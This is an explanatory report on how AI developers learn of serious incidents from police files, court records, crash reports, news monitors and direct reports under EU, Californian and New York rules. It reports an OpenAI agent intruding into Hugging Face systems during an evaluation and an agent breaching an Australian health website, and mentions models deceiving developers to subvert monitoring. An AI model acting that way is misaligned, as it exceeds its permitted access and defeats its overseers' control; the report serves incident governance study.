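# Finding Serious AI Incidents Through Outside Sources: Police Records, News, Social Media, Research Papers, Incident Databases and Direct Reports

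## What a serious AI incident is and why developers look beyond their own logs

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, such as a death, a wrongful arrest or a computer network break-in. The company that built the system may learn of one from its own logs and monitoring tools, or from outside sources such as the police, journalists, researchers, customers or the victims. European Union law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to keep track of serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, lists outside sources among the places developers should look for them.

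In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, learned of such an event from the victim, Hugging Face, a public platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an intruder in part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent had run the whole intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and that the intrusion had happened during what it described as a model evaluation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave in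 August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them, which is how OpenAI learned that the attack was its own.

OpenAI was running those agents itself, with no other company in between, but the victim still knew about the harm before OpenAI did. In most cases, news of harm has to pass through more people or companies before it reaches the developer.

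### Incidents, hazards, near misses and serious incidents

Databases and laws define "incident" differently, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has already led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection with human editors, also includes near harm, and it accepts events where the harm or near harm is only alleged. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, includes events that only potentially cause harm. Incident counts from these collections would therefore not be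 comparable even if each collection searched equally well.

Two further terms cover harm that has not happened. The OECD defines a *hazard* as an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not; the AIID calls a similar category an "issue". The narrower term *near miss* is used in the Code (available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, if a medical chatbot tends to overstate the safe dose of a common drug, that tendency is a hazard. If a patient sets out to follow the advice and a pharmacist steps in, that is a near miss. If the patient ends up in intensive care, that is a serious incident.

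*Serious incident* is the term that matters legally in the EU. The AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves it for cases where an incident or malfunction involving an AI system has one of these results, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
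- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" is important because it includes cases where a person read what a model wrote and then acted on it, which are also the cases where the developer sees the least.

California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones), SB 53, instead uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. In the first, someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. In the fourth, a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates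 materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer may have to report deception of that kind to the Californian authorities before anything has gone wrong outside the company, while the same discovery is not yet a serious incident under the EU definition. In other respects the EU definition is broader. A single person's serious illness can count, even without stolen weights, loss of control or catastrophe. The July intrusion does not meet California's loss-of-control criterion because nobody suffered bodily injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, took the case as proof that information-sharing requirements need to improve. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the act required death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage.

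The definition of a serious incident also determines how much outside sources can help. A hospital or newspaper can report that a chatbot misled a patient, but hardly anyone outside the company could notice a model misleading its overseers.

### Who stands between a model and the person it harms

The *developer* trains the model (EU law calls this company the "provider"). A *downstream provider* builds the model into its own product, such as an app that answers questions about medicines. A *downstream modifier* alters the model itself, for instance by training it further. A *deployer*, such as a chain of clinics, puts the product into use, and a *user* types in the questions. The person harmed may be the user or someone who never used the product.

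The clinic has the medical record. The app company knows who the customer was, what the customer saw on the screen, and any instructions the app added to the question. The developer has at most the text that passed through its servers, probably under the app company's account rather than the patient's name. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single party can see all the signals of harm, and that some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, come to light only if the affected people report them. For example, if a hiring tool marked one group of applicants down slightly every time, no single log entry would look alarming.

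A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download sees even less, because the copies run on other people's machines and send nothing back. Outside sources are almost the only way to learn of incidents involving those copies. The duty to track incidents still applies if the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 of the AI Act, in the amended wording set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has no exception for such models when they are openly released.

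Developers use automated classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine the conversations that the first set flagged, and developers periodically review aggregated logs. These methods are good at finding text that looks dangerous, but they cannot show which of a thousand alarming conversations ended in a death, because the death happened elsewhere. More logging would help a little, but it would reduce users' privacy.

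Sidhu and colleagues argue against relying on monitors alone, citing a figure from cloud computing. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which cover services such as Azure OpenAI. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors caught the rest. Of the incidents that monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms in generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

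These were service faults such as slow responses, failed deployments and bad output, not injuries. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share that came from outside the company. That share may well have fallen since the data end in early 2024, because 45.9% of the generative AI services were then still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The records also contain only the faults that a person or a monitor noticed.

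One category in the data does bear on harm to people. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents that the researchers studied in depth, the service returned a bad answer without any error. Users often found these faults, because a monitor that counts failed calls and timeouts doesn't detect them. A conversation in which an AI talks someone into a dangerous act looks much the same from the server, because the responses arrive promptly and in full, with no error code.

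Human reports also had a drawback, because engineers took longer to fix the faults that people reported than those that monitors caught. This was partly because a monitor's ticket often includes diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide, which a newspaper story about a chatbot lacks.

### Measure 9.1 of the Code, clause by clause

The Code covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the EU market. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the duties for these models would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Companies that sign the Code make ten commitments. The ninth is to track, document and report serious incidents, and Measure 9.1 covers how companies are to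 find those incidents.

Its opening sentence states that signatories "will consider the exemplary methods in Measure 3.5", which concerns post-market monitoring, the developer's monitoring of a model from release to retirement. Most of the eleven examples in Measure 3.5 are ways of hearing from people: end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident report forms, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), community-run tests and leaderboards, and frequent talks with the people a model affects. The developer can also watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, or support scientific study of the model by academics, regulators and independent researchers. The remaining three depend on the developer's own access: logging that preserves privacy, records of users who broke the rules and what happened as a result, and inspection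 of what outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

Signatories only have to "consider" a bug bounty, so one that did so and decided against it would still comply. Measure 3.5, however, requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

The next clause of Measure 9.1 commits signatories to reviewing outside material as well, "such as" police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The clause uses "will review", without a softening "consider", and "such as" leaves the list open, so a coroner's findings or a regulator's complaint file would also fit. It doesn't specify how often developers should look, in which languages, or how to judge whether a search was good enough. A company where one employee skims the headlines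 on Fridays and a company with a round-the-clock monitoring team could both claim to have reviewed the media. The closest thing to a minimum standard is in the ninth commitment itself, which requires resources appropriate to the severity of the incident and the degree of the model's involvement.

Under the last clause, signatories will "facilitate" reports from downstream modifiers, downstream providers, users and other third parties. These reports can go to the developer or to the authorities, meaning the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) and, where applicable, national regulators. The developer does this by informing these people of direct reporting channels, "if available". Read literally, a company without a channel does not have to tell them anything, although Measure 3.5 includes such channels among its examples. Third parties keep any reporting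 duties they have under Article 73 of the AI Act.

All this has to be in place early. In a recital to the Code, signatories acknowledge that by the time they learn of a serious incident, the relevant information may already be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

### Deadlines, and what is binding in December 2026

Measure 9.3 sets how soon a developer must first report an incident to the AI Office. The period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger the duty to report. Article 73 sets parallel deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control, or as safety parts of regulated products.

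| Result of the incident | Code, Measure 9.3 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days | no separate deadline |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

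Signatories to the Code send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

The five-day row covers cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A break-in that damages nobody's health, rights or property may therefore have a reporting deadline without clearly being a serious incident. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made that intrusion reportable but may not cover future incidents.

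American deadlines are mostly similar, though shorter for urgent cases. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* lists New York's deadline as 72 hours.

In the EU, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act makes tracking and reporting serious incidents a legal duty. The Code is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists, and developers that don't sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duty. Measure 9.1 therefore matters even outside the Code, because a developer that didn't check sources such as the news would have to explain how it finds incidents without them. The Commission has published a template for these reports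 and, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer, about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

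The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed the core rules on high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 73's start date, so its reporting duty has formally applied since August 2026. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see whom it could bind until the classification rules apply.

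The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but only a draft appeared, on 26 September. In it, the European Commission (2025) aims to follow the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible but does not cover the Article 55 duty, so the draft does not directly help developers of general-purpose models. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes how the draft would narrow the fundamental-rights category to significant interference on a large scale. The Commission later listed the guidance among its work for 2026 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No final version seems to have come out as of early December 2026.

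## Police files, court papers and regulators' records

Police forces, courts and safety regulators often hold the most reliable account of an AI incident, because someone with legal powers has examined evidence such as a phone, a wreck or a body. But they gather evidence to prosecute, settle a claim or order a recall, and seldom to find out what an AI model did. Whether the record mentions AI depends on what questions are on the form and whether an investigator thought to look.

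| Record | When the public sees it | How AI gets into it |
|---|---|---|
| Police file | At a press conference, at a trial, or never | An investigator finds chats on a phone or laptop, or the AI company calls |
| Civil complaint | In the United States, usually on filing | The person suing alleges it |
| Judgment | When the court publishes it | The judge discusses it, sometimes after the user has admitted it |
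| US crash report on automated driving | In monthly data releases | The form asks which type of automation was engaged |
| US medical-device report | Once the regulator has put it online | The reporter names the product or describes what its software did |

### What police find, and what a name reveals

Crime forms give police little room to record the use of AI. In the FBI's national system for recording crimes, officers can mark that an offender is suspected of using computer equipment, but the same mark covers both mobile phones and chatbots. Police therefore depend on searching a suspect's devices or hearing from the developer to learn that AI was involved.

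On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and, according to the authorities, died by suicide. Police searched his devices, and on 7 January the sheriff, Kevin McMahill, told reporters that they had "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) adds that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and what would set off certain types.

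Six days is quick for a police disclosure, but the only suspect was dead, so there was no trial to protect. Scripps News' *Investigators soldier used AI to plan Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion* reports that police still would not yet release all of a six-page document, which McMahill called a manifesto, found on Livelsberger's phone, because parts of it might be classified.

The police established that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT made the explosion possible. McMahill went further and called it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. But in the same Associated Press report, carried by Michigan Public (2025), officials were still uncertain exactly what had set off the 60 pounds of pyrotechnic material in the vehicle. An outsider would need to read ChatGPT's answers to judge whether they had made any difference.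 The police also said that Livelsberger had used generative AI "including ChatGPT", according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). If he also used other tools, their makers could not have learned it from that wording.

OpenAI had seen warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge case before the police did. On 10 February 2026 there was a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Canadian police alleged that the 18-year-old suspect, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

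The best public document on what OpenAI knew is a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025, an automated system detected an account violating the company's rules. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the criteria it had since adopted.

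After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for catching banned users who come back had missed her. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

So the company already ran the service that held the second account but lacked a reason to connect that account with her. The most useful thing a developer can take from a police announcement may be a name to search for. Searching takes little effort and can be done the same day, but it won't work if the person registered under a false name or used another company's app.

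Other accounts of the case need more care. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the American law firm Edelson, relies on Wall Street Journal reporting that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to call the police, and that the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed the part about staff considering a referral and rejecting it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). O'Leary's letter mentions neither the number of reviewers nor any disagreement among them. The AI Incident Database words its entry as an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the police.

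These documents establish that the suspect used ChatGPT, that some of her conversations were alarming enough for a ban, and when the ban happened. They do not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. CGTN (2026) reported on 22 February that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, and had said they were reviewing digital evidence, including the suspect's online activity. That evidence might establish more, but because the suspect is dead, there may never be a criminal trial to make it public.

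### Complaints, judgments and invented citations

A civil lawsuit can make public conversations that police would keep in their files. A bereaved family often has the dead person's phone, and the family's lawyers can quote the conversations on it at length. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and quoted his conversations with it.

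A complaint presents one side's case. The plaintiff's lawyers choose the quotations, and no court has tested them when the document becomes public. The company's reply isn't neutral either, since any concession may cost it money. A judgment would carry more weight, but it can take years, and there won't be one if the parties settle. Developers who have signed the Code can't wait for a judgment, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

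Court judgments appear quickly and in large numbers for one kind of AI error, in which lawyers or people representing themselves file documents that cite decisions invented by a chatbot. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by late November 2026.

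Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on invented material. An allegation by the other side isn't enough. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Each entry gives the court, the date, who used the AI, the tool if known, the type of error and the penalty.

A judge's decision can record an AI incident in detail. The June 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, identifies the tool and the false cases, and describes what the lawyers did after the problem came up. Two lawyers opposing an airline's motion had cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in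 bad faith, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

Few other AI incidents are as well documented as fake case citations that a chatbot generates for a court filing. The faulty output is in the court file, so nobody has to recover it from a phone. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The opposing side has good reason to check, and a judge who finds a fake has to deal with it, often in a published decision. When the same chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, no opponent checks the answer and no judge writes about it.

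Even this list adds some cases late. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. For 2026, Robert gives 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. If those figures go by the date of the case, 1,390 of the list's 2,334 cases date from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. More than 200 of the older cases would then have joined the list during 2026, well after the courts had dealt with them.

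Some of the apparent decline could disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The first quarter exceeds the third by only 86 cases, and he has had less time to find cases from the later quarters. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he may be right.

A more basic weakness for developers is that most entries in the list do not identify a particular language model, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to mid-December 2025. Some early entries in Charlotin's table give the tool as "Unidentified" or "Implied". A judge needs to know that the citation is false and who signed the document, but can usually decide on a penalty without knowing which company's model produced the citation.

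The list also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. Charlotin himself does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Most would not be serious incidents under the AI Act. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a New York judge, Linda Kevins, described the harm as wasted time and money for the court and the other side, and possible damage to the reputations of judges named as authors of fake opinions.

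### Crash reports: a form that asks about AI

AI incidents are best recorded for driverless cars, because in 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since June 2025.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least in certain places or conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies named in the order must report a crash on a public road if it was serious enough and the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

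The company has five days to report the most serious crashes, in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report, generally if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. A company that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

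The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines broadly. Notice includes information in any form from any internal or external source, and the order expressly lists media reports, customer reports, claims and lawsuits. An allegation is enough, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". Some commenters raised concerns about the definition in 2026, but NHTSA kept it. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and that checking each one first would delay them.

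A carmaker that reads about a crash in the newspaper therefore can't wait for its own engineers to confirm it before reporting it. But the American order applies only to information a company has *received*, so a company could comply without ever searching the news, as long as nobody sent it the story. The Code, by contrast, requires a search but doesn't require a report until there is a reasonable suspicion.

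NHTSA itself compares the companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check whether any company has left out a crash. In May 2026 the order named 106 companies, and the agency expected to receive each year about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 reports on automated driving systems.

Those numbers still don't show which companies are safer. NHTSA explains on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Fully driverless cars usually record crashes in detail, but Level 2 cars usually belong to private owners, and the maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. Companies whose cars send back more data can therefore appear to have more crashes. The public files also give only the month and year of each crash, which makes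 it harder to match a crash to a news story.

### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

The order defines "crash" much more narrowly than "notice". A crash requires a physical impact, so an incident in which a car breaks the law but hits nothing doesn't count as one.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a school bus that was letting children off in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its other side. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo car doing this.

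NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the event. Its opening file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt and counts one incident, with none reported by the manufacturer. The order did not require Waymo to report the incident, since the car had not touched anything. The agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

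Austin's school district then provided evidence that the crash reports could not, citing 19 documented incidents in a letter to Waymo. It asked the company to stop driving when pupils were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would comply with the district's request (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district could document so many incidents because it had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News reported.

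Other cities may have had fewer cameras. Education Week (2026) asked several school districts about such violations. The Austin and Atlanta districts had reported violations to local police, who cited Waymo. The Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, which is hard to interpret without knowing how it would have documented one.

In December NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency demanded the number of complaints, lawsuits and citations Waymo knew of, and an account of how the company had first learned of each incident. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a rate. A journalist or school district could not have found that number, but a regulator can require a company to provide it.

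Outside reports also helped to check whether the repair worked. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents to NHTSA that month, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo filed a formal recall in December. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete.

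In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus in Austin that was picking up pupils, then drove past while the stop arms were still out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car had first sent a message asking a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A bus camera could record the car's movements but not this exchange, so someone watching even good footage would reasonably blame the software.

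The footage showed the date, the place and the violation. Information about the exchange with Michigan came from the operator's side, and without it an investigator would have misunderstood the cause. In March the board was still determining the probable cause, which may well include both the software and the person who answered.

Reporting is much faster when a Waymo car hits someone. On 23 January 2026, one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing injuries that the company described as minor. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later. Some commenters on the order in 2026 wanted companies to report near misses too. NHTSA declined because of the extra work for industry, but it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and may hear the argument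 again. For now, NHTSA will depend on cameras and complaints to learn of problems like the one with the school buses.

### Medical devices: a duty to report, but no easy way to find the AI

The reporting system for medical devices is older than the one for driverless cars, and incidents involving AI are harder to find in it. An American manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, patients and doctors can report voluntarily, and the FDA puts reports in a public database.

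The report identifies the device by its brand, model and product type, so someone looking for AI incidents has to start from a list of devices known to contain AI, search for each one, and read the descriptions to see whether the AI was involved. For example, a scanner with AI image processing might be in the database because a cable overheated.

It is also unclear when a wrong answer from an AI device counts as a malfunction. Software that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray will miss some tumours even when it works as well as its maker promised. If the doctor misses the tumour too, the hospital may well record an ordinary missed diagnosis without considering the software, whereas it would be more likely to notice a broken pump.

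General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the system because their developers don't sell them as medical devices. If a patient took too much of a drug on a chatbot's advice, the overdose would probably appear in a hospital's notes, but the chatbot would appear there only if the patient mentioned it and a doctor wrote it down.

### Countries with closed files

Almost all the documents in these cases are North American, which reflects access to records as much as where harm occurs. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. In June 2026, the list had about 1,600 examples from 35 countries. The United States had the most, with 1,116, followed by Canada with 173 and Australia with 74.

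Local trackers can narrow the gap a little. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps one that reached 100 cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so his total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's. But in many European countries the public can't read a civil complaint, and courts publish only some of their judgments, often without the parties' names. A death like the one in *Raine* could lead to a lawsuit there without the conversations ever becoming public.

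This is a problem for the Code, which is meant mainly to protect people in Europe. A developer that thoroughly reviews public police and court records will learn about many more incidents in Texas than in Portugal. To learn about those in Portugal, it would need contacts with the police and regulators there, like those OpenAI promised to set up with Canadian police after Tumbler Ridge. Until it has them, it is likely to learn of a European case only if the victim's family, or a journalist they talk to, makes it public.

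## News reports

Journalists can report an AI incident even when police files and court papers stay closed. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is a public website that searches the world's news for such events every day. In late November 2026, it listed a case from Portugal. Two candidates had allegedly used AI-enabled smart glasses and hidden cameras to cheat in the entrance exam for medical specialties. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the monitor started with the press because many other incidents never become public.

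### How AIM turns news into records

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the platform handles more than 150,000 articles a day. When the OECD launched AIM, it gave figures of 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, so the two daily totals may count different things. AIM uses only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".

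This first step already misses some incidents, because a story must mention AI to get a tag. For instance, no search for AI news could have linked the Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas to a chatbot until the sheriff mentioned ChatGPT six days later.

Two language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The smaller one, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes events that look unrelated, and the larger one, GPT-4o, checks the rest. AIM handles about 1,000 AI events a day and discards nearly all of them, so running the cheaper model first presumably saves a lot of money.

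So far the models have used only Event Registry's summary of each event. The same two models then classify every article from its text, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If the models labeled the summary an incident but classify two of the three articles as hazards, AIM changes the event's label to "hazard". If they classify none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

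This vote gives every article the same weight, however good its evidence. If ten newspapers reprint an agency story saying a chatbot "could" endanger patients, those copies may outvote the one article by a reporter who found a patient in hospital. A developer searching AIM for serious incidents should therefore search the hazards too.

Another model, o3-mini, writes the record, including a title, a summary, the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It uses only three articles, each from a different outlet, which AIM picks by how the outlets rank in their own countries. If only a small local paper named the chatbot, the name may well be missing from the record. The summaries can also contain errors. Two records from November 2026 about South Korea, one on data breaches and one on smart glasses in school exams, date the events to 2023, probably because the model guessed the year.

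Finally, AIM checks whether it already has a record of the event. It converts the summary into a list of numbers that represents the summary's meaning, and finds the ten existing records with the most similar lists. It compares them by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows' directions match. AIM then uses o3-mini to determine whether any of the ten belongs with the new event. If none does, AIM creates a new record.

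AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD chose that period to catch the peak of media coverage, and it acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The summary of a later story about an arrest, a lawsuit or a new law may also differ too much from the original for the similarity check to connect them. This affects serious incidents most, because deaths lead to inquests and trials that the press covers months or years later.

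An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website in June 2026. The OECD's *AIM* lists this breach as an incident dated 10 November, because the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had announced an AI safety regulator in response. Anyone using AIM to count incidents by month would put the breach in November, and would count it twice if AIM also has a record from the first reports.

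Some duplicates appear much sooner. On 5 December AIM listed a warning by Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, about AI and Russian "cognitive warfare". The next day it listed what seems to be the same warning by "Blayze Metroweli". The spelling suggests that the later record came from an article in another alphabet.

### What AIM counts

The OECD's methodology puts AIM's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The live list in the OECD's *AIM* grew from about 18,935 records on 10 November 2026 to about 19,672 on 6 December, or roughly 28 a day, which fits the higher figure. That rate is only approximate, because the OECD has also been reclassifying records from before November 2024, which could add or remove some.

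Many of these records describe no harm. Of the eight records dated 27 November that AIM showed that day, six were hazards. Four of those were only warnings or forecasts, from an AI safety researcher, the bank JP Morgan, the Bank of Japan and Germany's financial regulator. The list for the day before included a warning from the Pope. A speech about the dangers of AI hardly fits the OECD's definition of a hazard.

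AIM also applies the "incident" label broadly. It used the label for a report that the software company SAP was considering at least 10,000 job cuts. It also used it for a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before an 81-year-old man lost any money, even though AIM's explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted". A developer looking for serious incidents as the AI Act defines them would have to discard much of what AIM collects.

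AIM has changed since the OECD described its method. That description has three categories, but by November 2026 AIM's explanations also mentioned "Complementary Information", for updates on earlier incidents or responses to them, and "Beneficial Use", for AI that counters some outside harm. The OECD may also have replaced the language models.

The OECD also planned to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and a form for open submissions. In early December 2026 it still described AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor" in its test phase, and it doesn't seem to have added any of these. AIM can still pick up court cases from press coverage. In November it recorded the conviction of Christopher Woolcott, who had used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid in Britain.

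### Why the count can rise while the share falls

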